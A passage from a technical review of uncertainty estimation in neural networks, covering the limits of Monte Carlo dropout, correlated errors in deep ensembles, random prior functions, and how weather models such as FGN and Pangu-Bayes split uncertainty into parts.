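| 10 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

As the dataset grows, the data determine the weight and the exact variance falls towards zero. The dropout variance rises instead, because weight decay has less influence and the weight grows to its full size. Retraining on more data therefore changes the scale of the dropout variance, but the variance stays proportional to x² and never shrinks to zero.

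### Osband's objection

In a 2016 workshop paper on the "dangers of dropout", Ian Osband argued that dropout variance behaves like risk (aleatoric uncertainty) rather than epistemic uncertainty. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin. After thousands of flips, half of them heads, a forecaster is nearly certain that the chance of heads is 0.5 but still cannot predict the next flip.

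Osband and colleagues also prove that duplicating a dataset doesn't change the dropout variance. Training minimises an average over the examples, and copying every example a thousand times leaves that average unchanged, so the trained weights and the spread across dropout masks stay the same too. They call this result "somewhat contrived", and it does assume a fixed dropout rate and weight decay. With a fixed prior, the Bayesian derivation reduces the weight decay as the dataset grows. The table above includes that reduction, and the variance still doesn't fall.

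Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected an error in Osband's original calculation and extended it. Their model adds up the contributions of K units, which dropout switches off with probability p, to fit outcomes with an average of ȳ. After training,

dropout variance = K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)².

The formula doesn't include the number of outcomes or their scatter. To test the formula, Verdoja and Kyrki trained a model with 500 units on 3,200 outcomes that averaged 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.050. They measured 0.058 when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when it was 10. So dropout variance, like noise, isn't removed by more data, but it isn't a usable estimate of the noise.

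Dropout variance does depend on the size of the output. Doubling ȳ quadruples the variance, and Verdoja and Kyrki saw uncertainty grow with the output in larger, non-linear networks too. A forecast of a car 100 metres away could therefore look more uncertain than one of a car 10 metres away just because the number is larger. In another test, the outcomes scattered around a constant, and the network had a bias term in its last layer. Training set the bias to that constant and the other weights to zero, so the dropout variance disappeared.

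### Learning the dropout rate

Gal's answer is to let the dropout rate change. *Deep Insights* proves for linear regression that the best rate, and with it the dropout variance, goes to zero as the amount of data grows without limit. Practitioners had usually tuned the rate by training several networks and comparing them on held-out data, which takes a lot of compute for large models and is impractical for a robot that keeps collecting data.

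In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) let gradient descent adjust the dropout rate during training. An ordinary dropout mask consists of zeros and ones, which don't change smoothly with the rate, so they replaced it with values that do, most of them close to 0 or 1. They also added a loss term that pulls each layer's rate towards 0.5. Its weight is proportional to the number of units in the layer and inversely proportional to the number of training examples, so with enough data, fitting the data has more influence than this term and the rate falls.

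In a test on points scattered around a straight line, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 with 10 training points. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the spread across masks was smaller. Learned rates therefore largely address the complaint that dropout ignores the amount of data, although Osband and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees how quickly the spread approaches the exact answer. The training objective can also favour a poor rate. In one setting in *Deep Insights*, it favoured 0.5 even though the network predicted test data better without dropout.

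A learned dropout rate is also the same for every input. In the linear model with fixed weights, changing the rate p multiplies the variance by the same factor everywhere, so it can't raise the variance in the gap relative to the clusters. The straight-line experiment drew its test inputs from the same range as its training inputs, so it doesn't show whether the spread is larger where data is missing.

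### Two clusters and the space between them

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that some networks can never show extra uncertainty in a gap between clusters of training data. The theorem covers fully connected networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, in which dropout applies to the hidden units but not to the inputs. The dropout variance of such a network is a convex function of the input, so on a straight line between two points it never exceeds the larger of its values at the ends. For example, if the variance is 0.01 at a point in one cluster and 0.02 at a point in another, it is at most 0.02 anywhere on the line between them.

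The proof is short. Hidden unit i outputs max(0, aᵢ(x)), where aᵢ(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Dropout switches the units off independently, so their variances add up:

dropout variance = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) · max(0, aᵢ(x))².

Here wᵢ is the unit's outgoing weight, which is either zero or its learned value, depending on the mask. Each term is convex because it is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other, and a sum of convex functions is also convex. This is true however the network is trained, even with a better optimiser or a learned dropout rate.

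A convex function can still rise steeply outside the data, so the theorem is compatible with Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide forecasts, in which the spread widened well past the end of the record. Those forecasts tested extrapolation in only one direction, so they don't show how the spread behaves in a gap with data on both sides.

The restriction disappears with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that such a network can match any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance as closely as one likes, at any dropout rate between 0 and 1. But if dropout also applies to the inputs, the variance cannot be small at two points where the average outputs differ greatly, no matter how deep the network is.

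The result for deep networks guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Foong and colleagues trained networks on two clusters of points in a plane and compared them with a Gaussian process that gives the exact Bayesian answer for an infinitely wide network. The exact answer was much less certain between the clusters than at them. The dropout networks were often overconfident by a factor of about ten in the gap and somewhat underconfident at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. When the researchers started training from weights that already gave the right pattern of uncertainty, the usual objective removed the extra uncertainty in the gap, so the objective is at least part of the cause.

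They also measured how much this hurts accuracy in practice, using 11,934 records from a naval propulsion plant. For each method, they started with five records and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the record with the highest variance. The table compares the resulting test error with the error after adding records at random. A model that always predicts the average would have an error of about 1.

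| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, by variance | Gaussian process, random | Dropout, by variance | Dropout, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing records by dropout variance was far worse than choosing at random. With more layers the choice made little difference, while the exact calculation cut the error by a factor of about three. Dropout missed many clusters because its variance did not fall at clusters it had already sampled heavily, much as Osband's objection would predict. Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had seen approximate methods fail on it, so it illustrates a possible failure rather than a typical case.

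### The 2025 gap experiments

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, directly tested whether dropout variance grows away from the training data. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy curve, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 except for a gap from −0.5 to 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, sampling the Bayesian network's weights from the posterior with a slower and more accurate method.

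The forecasts of all three models improved with more data. The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network were narrow near the data and wide in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout intervals had roughly the same width everywhere. When Djupskås and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout intervals widened, but no more in the gap than elsewhere.

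The two-dimensional test left a circular hole in the training data, in a region where the surface had ripples. The Gaussian process was trained on 500 points and the dropout network on 10,000, which gave them similar accuracy where they had data. Inside the hole, the Gaussian process's variance rose, while the dropout network made large errors with the same variance as everywhere else.

Djupskås and colleagues then pooled the predictions of several dropout networks trained from different random seeds. The intervals widened in the gap and at the ends, much like those of the Bayesian models, because separately trained networks differ most where data is scarce. The match was even closer when they trained the networks without dropout. In this experiment, the useful part of the signal came from the separate training runs, so getting it required training several networks.

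These networks have two hidden layers, so Foong and colleagues' theorem does not rule out a better result. Their small size, 32 units per layer, may be part of the problem. *Deep Insights* recommends networks with many more weights than the task needs, because they can fit the same data in more ways and so give more uncertainty far from it. The dropout rate was also the same for every dataset size. Djupskås and colleagues want more experiments before anyone rejects the method altogether, and advise against reading dropout variance as epistemic uncertainty without checking it first.

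### Is dropout Bayesian?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) that the posterior implied by dropout is an artefact of the method. Suppose a model has learned the weights 3 and 1, and dropout sets each to zero with probability 0.5. The implied posterior gives a probability of one quarter to each of the pairs (3, 1), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). With plenty of data showing that both weights matter, the exact posterior would be concentrated close to (3, 1), but dropout would still give a probability of three quarters to pairs in which at least one weight is zero.

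Their demonstration used a curve made of ten overlapping bumps of random heights. Dropout could produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 curves, none of which was the true one, so it gave the true curve a probability of zero. This alone doesn't make dropout variance uninformative, because a deep ensemble of five networks also almost certainly excludes the true function, and its disagreement can still be informative. The more serious objection is to how dropout generates its curves. Each network in an ensemble is fitted to the data, whereas dropout fits one set of weights and produces the others by setting some of those weights to zero.

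Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest reading dropout as a change to the model, which adds a prior belief that many weights are exactly zero. *Deep Insights* had earlier started from a prior of this kind and derived an approximate posterior much like dropout, except that the probability of removing a weight depends on the data. So the critics and the defender agree that dropout fits a prior in which weights can be exactly zero, and that standard dropout, with its fixed rate, is at best a rough approximation to the matching posterior. Whether standard dropout counts as "Bayesian" matters little to someone using the forecasts. A poor posterior over weights can still give a useful spread of predictions, and the derivation doesn't guarantee one.

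### Evidence from medical images

Dropout is a popular way to estimate uncertainty in medical imaging, but studies from 2026 report conflicting results on how well it works there. Most of them test whether the variance is higher where the model makes errors, which is related to, but different from, whether it grows with distance from the training data.

*A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compares dropout with test-time augmentation, which runs one network on several altered copies of the same image and measures how much the results differ. Augmentation was better at identifying badly segmented images in all 24 comparisons, across four datasets, when both methods used the same number of passes (two, four or six). It also beat all ten independent repetitions of the dropout passes. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), whose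 task includes tracing blood vessels, finds that dropout marks large regions as somewhat uncertain instead of locating the errors.

*Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) reports the opposite result. It tests uncertainty measures on a diffusion model that generates CT scans, and dropout was the best overall choice, including on images unlike the training data. The paper suggests that the dropout masks produce closely related networks whose disagreement varies smoothly across neighbouring pixels. This similarity makes dropout networks a poor substitute for separate training runs, but it may be an advantage when the task is to mark a region of an image.

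Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, show that results also depend on how one turns the passes into a score. Their networks graded eye photographs for diabetic damage and referred the most uncertain cases to a doctor. One rule measured uncertainty about the severe grades, and another measured how much probability moved between mild and severe grades from one pass to the next. The table shows how many severe cases each rule missed.

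| Source of the passes | Uncertainty about severe grades | Movement between mild and severe |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled weights (a variational Bayesian network) | 0.285 | 0.416 |
| Dropout | 0.419 | 0.197 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.390 | 0.223 |

Toure and Stephens attribute the reversal under dropout to its tendency to be falsely confident in some regions. But the ensemble reversed the order too, so false confidence specific to dropout can't be the whole explanation. Dropout with the better-suited rule also had the lowest score in the table. Researchers who try only one rule could easily conclude that dropout is worse than it is.

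### Where ranking is enough

For an alarm, or a penalty like the one Henaff and colleagues used for driving, dropout variance only has to be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) supports this use of dropout. On brain signals recorded while people imagined movements, dropout detected unfamiliar signals better than all the other methods, and a deep ensemble came second.

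This reply holds for complaints about scale, such as a dropout rate that is too high, but not for a variance that is flat or lowest in the gap, because the ranking itself is then wrong. How often that matters depends on the input. A picture has thousands of pixels, so a new one will rarely lie between training pictures in the geometric sense, as Foong and colleagues acknowledge. But they found the same overconfidence between clusters in five dimensions, and some inputs to a driving model are just a few numbers. For example, recordings might contain cars travelling at 10 and 30 metres per second but none at 20, which leaves a gap between those speeds.

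The position of the dropout layers can affect the ranking too. When dropout applies only to the last hidden layer, the earlier layers are fixed, so Foong and colleagues' proof holds with the features entering that layer in place of the input. If a case's features lie between those of two familiar cases, its variance then can't exceed the larger of their two variances. This may help explain why *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* finds dropout weaker when it applies only to the final part of the network, and often stronger when it applies only to the deep middle layers. Verdoja and Kyrki also favour the inner layers for tasks with widely varying outputs, because later non-linear layers can reduce the effect of output size on the variance.

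### Testing a particular model

The answer depends on depth, size, dropout rate and placement, so it has to be tested for a given model, which can be done by creating a gap in the training data. For a driving model, one could remove every recording with a speed between 18 and 22 metres per second, train on the rest several times from different seeds, and compare the dropout variance on the removed recordings with the variance on held-out recordings at other speeds. The two groups should have outputs of similar size, or the comparison may only pick up the effect that Verdoja and Kyrki describe. Removing the highest speeds instead would test extrapolation, where dropout variance is more likely to grow.

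The test should also measure prediction error on the removed recordings. If the error rises in the gap but the variance does not, dropout variance has failed for that kind of gap. If neither rises, the network has interpolated well, and the test needs a harder gap. If the variance does rise, putting the recordings back and retraining should lower it. This checks that the variance rose because data was missing, not because traffic at those speeds is always unpredictable. The repeated training runs also form a small ensemble, so the same experiment shows whether disagreement between their predictions gives a better warning than dropout variance.

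## When ensemble members agree and are all wrong

An ensemble's spread measures how far its members are from one another, which can differ greatly from how far they are from the truth. Suppose five networks predict a quantity that has no noise, so that every miss is the models' own error. Each member's error averages zero over many cases and has a variance of 1, and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Each error then splits into a part common to all five members, with a variance of 0.9, and a part specific to that member, with a variance of 0.1. The common part shifts all five predictions equally and doesn't affect their spread, so the expected sample variance of the predictions is only 0.1. Averaging the members divides the variance of the specific part by five but leaves the common part unchanged:

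expected squared error of the average = 0.9 + 0.1/5 = 0.92.

The ensemble typically misses by about 0.96, while the standard deviation of its members is about 0.32. If the members' errors were uncorrelated, their expected spread would be 1 and the squared error of their average would be 0.2, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.45.

If M members each have an expected squared error of 1 and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their expected spread is 1 − ρ and the expected squared error of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/M. Adding members therefore helps very little when ρ is high. At ρ = 0.9, the average of a hundred networks would still have an expected squared error of 0.901. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit for groups of language models that vote on an answer.

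The spread is hard to correct when the correlation varies between inputs, because it can then be equally small where the common error is negligible and where it is large. If the correlation were 0.9 on every input, the squared error would be 9.2 times the spread everywhere, and one could multiply the spread by 9.2.

### Where shared errors come from

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. They share the data, the architecture and the training objective, and any of these can cause all members to make the same error.

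If the software that extracts vehicle positions from highway video places every truck one metre too far forward, every ensemble member will learn to predict trucks one metre too far forward. Training on more video processed by the same software will lower the ensemble's estimated uncertainty without correcting the error.

*Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) shows how architecture can cause shared errors. It fitted ensembles of networks of various sizes to a known function. Large networks disagreed outside the range of the training data, as they should. Networks too small to represent the function also made errors inside that range, but the disagreement among them did not reflect those errors. A learned variance output did reflect them, so the paper recommends combining it with ensemble disagreement.

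In the swerving example, the members share an error because training with squared error leads each of them to predict the middle. Their agreement correctly indicates that more data would not change the forecast, but not that the car will be in the middle.

### Comparing an ensemble with one larger network

Ensemble predictions are usually more uncertain on unfamiliar data, and a common explanation is that the members disagree more there. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation and asked more broadly whether ensembles offer anything a larger single network does not.

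They measured a classifier's uncertainty as U = 1 − Σ p², where the sum runs over the probabilities of all classes. For an ensemble,

U of the averaged forecast = average U of the members + variance between the members' probabilities.

If one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, an average of 0.34. Averaging their forecasts gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, with an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference between 0.42 and 0.34, which is 0.08, measures how much the members disagree.

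Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five networks each. They tested them on ordinary test images and on shifted images, which came from other collections or had distortions such as blur or fog. The members disagreed more on the shifted images, but each member was also less certain. At equal average uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same for ordinary and shifted images. Disagreement therefore added little to what the members' own probabilities already showed. Exact Bayesian inference on a simpler problem did give more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs under the same comparison, so the test could detect a difference.

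The researchers then compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected set of similar images. They predicted better than a single small network, largely on the same images. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new images, about what one would expect from two ensembles of equal accuracy.

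One study used 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models to measure how performance on ordinary images predicts performance on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same relationship as single networks, so they did better on shifted images only to the extent that they did better on ordinary ones.

These results are consistent with the earlier finding that an ensemble beats its individual members, and Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a network. The shifted images belonged to the same classes as the training images, which is a milder test than showing letters to a network trained on digits. The argument also depends on each member having its own useful uncertainty estimate. A predictive model trained on squared error outputs a single answer without such an estimate, so disagreement between members may be the only signal available.

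### Why very large networks may disagree less

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts from the fact that averages of groups of networks differ less than the individual networks do. With M independently trained networks per group, the variance between the averages is 1/M of the variance between individual networks. Kirsch sorted 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups of one to twelve. As the groups grew, their averaged predictions disagreed less on photographs of house numbers, and this disagreement became somewhat less useful for distinguishing those photographs from CIFAR-10 images.

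Kirsch suggests that a very wide network already works like such an average. Each layer adds up contributions from many units, so random differences between the units partly cancel. Wide networks trained from different starting weights would then make similar predictions, even on inputs far from the training data. Kirsch calls this loss of disagreement "epistemic uncertainty collapse".

To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST digits at several widths. As the networks got wider, they disagreed less on the digits and on pictures of clothing and house numbers, while their accuracy on the digits stayed about the same. In the opening calculation, if greater width reduced the variance of the member-specific error from 0.1 to 0.01 without changing the common error, the spread would fall by a factor of ten, but the squared error of the average would fall only from 0.92 to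 0.902.

Disagreement can still be useful as an alarm when it shrinks. When Kirsch repeated an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath, wider networks were slightly better at telling clothing from digits, because that task depends on how the inputs rank by disagreement. Fellaji and Pennerath had found the same on digits, but on CIFAR-10 their wider networks were much worse at detection.

Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by selecting different subsets of its weights that still classified the training digits well. The extracted networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks did. This fits the idea that a wide network contains an ensemble, but the procedure favored subsets that differed from one another, so it may have created some of the disagreement. Kirsch acknowledges the experiments do not prove the explanation.

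### Graph networks that learn the same function

Graph neural networks can collapse in this way even at ordinary sizes. They process connected points, such as the atoms of a molecule or locations on a road network, and each layer updates every point using information from its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets.

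One task was to estimate traffic speeds at unmeasured points on a road network. The table includes a constant forecast, which gives every point the same mean and variance. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Negative log-likelihood | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
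| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant forecast, but it was so overconfident that its likelihood score was much worse. The Gaussian process's uncertainty increased away from the measured points, whereas the ensemble's was low almost everywhere.

Ensembles did slightly better on the other datasets. For classification, they assigned the correct answers less than 1% more probability than a single network did. For regression, the gain was typically about 5% and at most 14%. The corresponding gains in earlier image studies were around 20%.

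Vieira and colleagues also trained on sparsely connected parts of two graphs and tested on densely connected parts. On one graph, the share of variance the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36. The ensemble still gave the outcomes less than 3% more probability than a single network did, although such a large drop in accuracy should have made its members disagree more. On the other graph, the gain in probability was below 1%.

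The members had learned different weights. Averaging their weights generally produced a worse network than any single member, which would be unlikely if the weights were nearly equal. Yet their predictions were almost the same, unlike in Fort and colleagues' image classifiers, where different weights came with different predictions. Comparing weights is therefore not a reliable way to check an ensemble's diversity.

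The proposed explanation is that graph networks make neighbouring points similar. Vieira and colleagues measure the roughness of a forecast by adding up the squared differences between neighbours. If all members fit the training points exactly, then

total variance between members ≤ (ρ − E) / λ.

Here ρ is an upper limit on the members' average roughness, and E is the lowest roughness of any forecast that fits the training points. λ is larger when the remaining points are better connected to the training points. In a chain of three points with known values at both ends, λ is 2. If ρ exceeds E by 0.02, the variance at the middle point is at most 0.01.

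This limit on disagreement applies whether or not the real values are smooth. If the middle point is a traffic jam between two free-flowing stretches, smooth forecasts will all miss it. The limit covers only predictions for individual points, and it doesn't explain why the Bayesian graph network did better than the ensemble on the traffic data.

### Giving each member a fixed random function

Osband and colleagues proposed a way to keep members apart where they have no data. The forecast of member k becomes

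fₖ(x) + α pₖ(x),

where fₖ is the network being trained, pₖ is a random network that never changes, and α sets the size of its contribution. Training adjusts fₖ until the sum fits the data. Near the training data, fₖ cancels the random function, so the members agree. Elsewhere, nothing makes it do so.

In the linear example, weight decay made the members agree about sideways cars without any data on them. If each member also has a fixed term cₖx₂, where x₂ is 1 for a sideways car and cₖ is a different random number for each member, their forecasts for a sideways car will differ. Once the data include enough sideways cars, training largely cancels the random terms and the disagreement disappears.

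For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues proved that each member is an exact draw from the Bayesian posterior if training also adds suitable random noise to each member's outcomes. Their neural network experiments tested exploration, using ensembles that predicted future reward instead of the next state. In one game, the player had to make the correct choice up to 60 times in a row to earn a reward, with a small penalty each time. Without random functions, all members could learn to predict zero reward everywhere, which gave the player no reason to explore. Only the ensemble with random functions solved the largest versions of the game. It was also the only method that learned to swing up and balance a pole on a cart.

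In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) found that, on artificial classification problems, random functions made no measurable difference to predictions for one input at a time. They clearly improved joint predictions, which give probabilities for several outcomes together. The difference matters for a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The chance of heads on one flip is 50%, as with a fair coin, but two flips always match. A forecaster who treats this coin as fair therefore gives the right probability for each flip but the wrong probabilities for pairs of flips. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 with 100 ensemble members, so tests that score one forecast at a time can miss the main benefit of random functions.

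The disadvantage is that the size of the disagreement far from the data depends heavily on α, which someone has to choose. The disagreement is therefore better suited to ranking inputs than to predicting how large an error will be. Random functions also did not help the small networks in *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, whose errors occurred within the training range.

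### Varying the data or the architecture

Training each member on a different random sample of the data also makes the members differ, although it made Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ensembles worse. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the effect depends on noise in the labels. On ordinary CIFAR-10, resampling didn't improve ensembles that already used well-tuned random functions, and leaving out half the examples for each member made results worse. But when they gave wrong labels to a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes, leaving out 10% or 25% of the examples improved joint predictions, while random functions barely helped.

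To test whether members with different architectures are less likely to share errors, Abe and colleagues combined networks of similar accuracy from many architectures. These mixed ensembles were no more robust to shifted images than their accuracy on ordinary images predicted.

Different language models also often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

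### Pushing the members apart

The members of a last-layer ensemble share one network except for the final layer, which is separate for each member. This saves computation, but sharing so much makes the members especially likely to become alike. In *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025) trained last-layer ensembles with 100 members, and in some experiments the members' diversity fell to almost zero after long training.

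Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*. An existing remedy makes the members' weights differ, but that had little effect on their predictions. Gillis and colleagues instead gave each member a small extra layer and added a penalty when the outputs of those layers varied together across training examples. The table compares the two remedies with a full deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 images.

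| Ensemble | Variance between members' predictions | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, different weights | 0.00005 | 0.135 |
| Last layer, different outputs | 0.0093 | 0.090 |
| Ten separate networks | 0.0221 | 0.035 |

On both measures, the new penalty closed a little under half of the gap between the existing remedy and the separate networks. On two stronger networks, it raised the detection score for house-number photographs from 0.892 to 0.912 and from 0.922 to 0.946, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Images of unfamiliar objects were harder to detect, and the penalty clearly helped on only one of the two networks.

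Last-layer ensembles also have a limit that no such penalty can remove. If the shared part of the network gives an unfamiliar image the same internal features as a familiar one, every last layer receives the same input for both and so gives the same output. Gillis and Trappenberg list the diversity of last layers as an open problem.

### Too little diversity or misleading data

These remedies help when the data don't determine the answer but training leads every member to the same answer. The linear model with weight decay is an example, because the recordings contain no information about sideways cars, and a random function reveals that gap.

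The random functions don't help with the misplaced trucks. The recordings contain many trucks, all in the wrong place, so training cancels each member's random function on these examples, and every member learns the wrong positions. Resampling the recordings or changing the architecture won't help either, because every sample contains the same error. Forcing the members to disagree on these examples would make them fit the recordings less well without showing which position was right.

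Suppose that in every recording where cars brake at a lane end, a warning sign is also visible. A model could learn to predict braking from the lane, the sign or both. If all ensemble members rely on the sign, they will agree and be wrong at a lane end without one. Greater diversity among the members could help, but only if it leads some of them to rely on the lane.

Comparing the members' predictions with one another cannot reveal an error they all share, because adding the same error to every prediction leaves the differences between them unchanged. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for shared errors by counting contradictions, but this method has the same limit when the models' errors are consistent with one another. Detecting such errors requires comparing the predictions with actual outcomes.

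Once outcomes are known, one can multiply the errors of each pair of members and average the products. In the opening calculation, this gives 0.9, the variance of the common error. For classifiers, *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) counts how often two members give the same wrong answer and how often they give different wrong ones. In its example, five models classify three images, giving 30 pairwise comparisons. The two models give the same wrong answer in 12 of these (a rate of 0.40) and different wrong answers in seven (0.23).

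Noise in the outcome can distort the average product of errors because it affects every member's error equally. In the swerving example, the average product is 1 even though all members predict the correct mean. Comparing predictions with the mean of several outcomes from the same starting state reduces this distortion, and that mean is easiest to obtain in a simulator.

Retraining can then help identify the cause. The first step is to retrain the members on the same data with larger random functions or different architectures. If their disagreement rises much more on the cases they got wrong than on those they got right, the original ensemble probably wasn't diverse enough. If they still agree on the same wrong answers, the next step is to train on data from an independent source, such as another camera system with different tracking software. If the error disappears with the new data but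 persists with more data from the old source, the old data were misleading.

The outcomes used for checking must also be independent of the suspected fault. Held-out recordings from the old source also show the trucks one metre too far forward, so an ensemble that has learned this error will appear accurate.

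## Whether randomness and lack of knowledge can be measured separately

If a forecasting system trains several networks and gives each one a random input, its forecasts vary both between networks and within each network. The review *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual interpretation, that the random input represents aleatoric uncertainty and the differences between networks represent epistemic uncertainty. Critics argue that this split is unsound, or that nobody can estimate it from a model's outputs.

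The split between randomness and lack of knowledge may be exact within a specified model, it may match a division in the world between chance and ignorance, and it may help people make decisions. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

### Four networks with random inputs

The weather model FGN combines the two methods. Each of its four networks takes the two most recent states of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. A random vector of 32 numbers changes how every normalization layer in the network rescales the signals passing through it. All locations share this vector, so one draw changes the whole weather map together. Alet and colleagues suggest that this keeps the maps coherent even though the training loss, the CRPS, scores each location separately.

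Training with the CRPS fits the variation within each network to real outcomes. Each network's loss doesn't depend on the other three networks, so the disagreement between them is whatever difference remains after they are trained separately. To make a forecast, the system uses the same network throughout and draws a new vector at every six-hour step. It makes 14 forecasts with each of the four networks, 56 in all.

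On 2023 weather, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time, with an average improvement of 6.5%. Its spread-skill ratio stayed close to 1 up to 15 days ahead. Its average cyclone track was about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's was two days ahead.

These scores describe all 56 forecasts together, so they show that the combined spread is well calibrated, but not that the disagreement between networks measures epistemic uncertainty. Alet and colleagues also tested single networks that matched GenCast's size and 12-hour time step.

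| Version of FGN | Networks | Share of comparisons won against GenCast | Average improvement in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained on single steps | 1 | over 90% | 2.7% |
| Small, also trained on rollouts | 1 | 99% | 4% |
| Full | 4 | 99.9% | 6.5% |

One network with a random input is therefore enough to beat GenCast. The full version has more networks, but they are also larger and take shorter time steps, so the table doesn't show how much of the last 2.5 percentage points comes from the ensemble. A direct test of the epistemic reading would measure the networks' disagreement by itself, for example by checking whether it shrinks when all four train on more years of weather.

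The random input may also represent some of what a network has failed to learn, as it did in Greenbury and colleagues' tests on deterministic simulators. Some differences between networks can be fixed without more data. When one network trained during FGN's development made some unstable forecasts, Alet and colleagues fixed the problem by training a replacement from another random seed.

### Crossing two sources of variation

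*Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents Pangu-Bayes, a weather model designed to separate two sources of variation. Each weight of its forecasting network has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value, and drawing a value for every weight gives one parameter set. A smaller network takes the two latest weather states and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for a perturbation at each location. At every step, the system adds a random draw of this perturbation to the current state before predicting the next one. Combining eight parameter sets with six perturbations each gives 48 forecasts.

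Hu and colleagues split the variance of a forecast quantity, such as the temperature in one place, by first averaging the six forecasts for each of the eight parameter sets. The variance of these eight averages is the model part. The variance among the six forecasts for each set, averaged over the sets, is the state part. By the law of total variance, the two parts add up to the variance of the distribution that the 48 forecasts sample.

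Estimating the parts from 48 forecasts makes the model part too large on average. Each parameter set's average comes from only six forecasts, so it varies by chance, which adds one-sixth of the state part to the estimated model part. If all eight parameter sets were identical and the state part were 6, the formula would still give a model part of 1 on average. Subtracting one-sixth of the estimated state part would correct this.

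The split is also not unique, even with unlimited forecasts. Suppose the current air pressure is equally likely to be slightly higher or slightly lower than measured. One parameter set moves a storm north if the pressure is higher and south if it is lower, and another does the reverse. Averaged over the two pressures, both parameter sets predict the same position, so the formula assigns all of the variance to the state. Averaging over the parameter sets first is equally valid. At either pressure, one set predicts north and the other south, so the averages are again equal, and the formula assigns all of the variance to the model. Both calculations are exact, but the variance comes from the two sources acting together, so the order of the calculation decides which source it is assigned to.

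Hu and colleagues describe the split as exact for their model, but not as the only way to divide the causes of uncertainty in the atmosphere.

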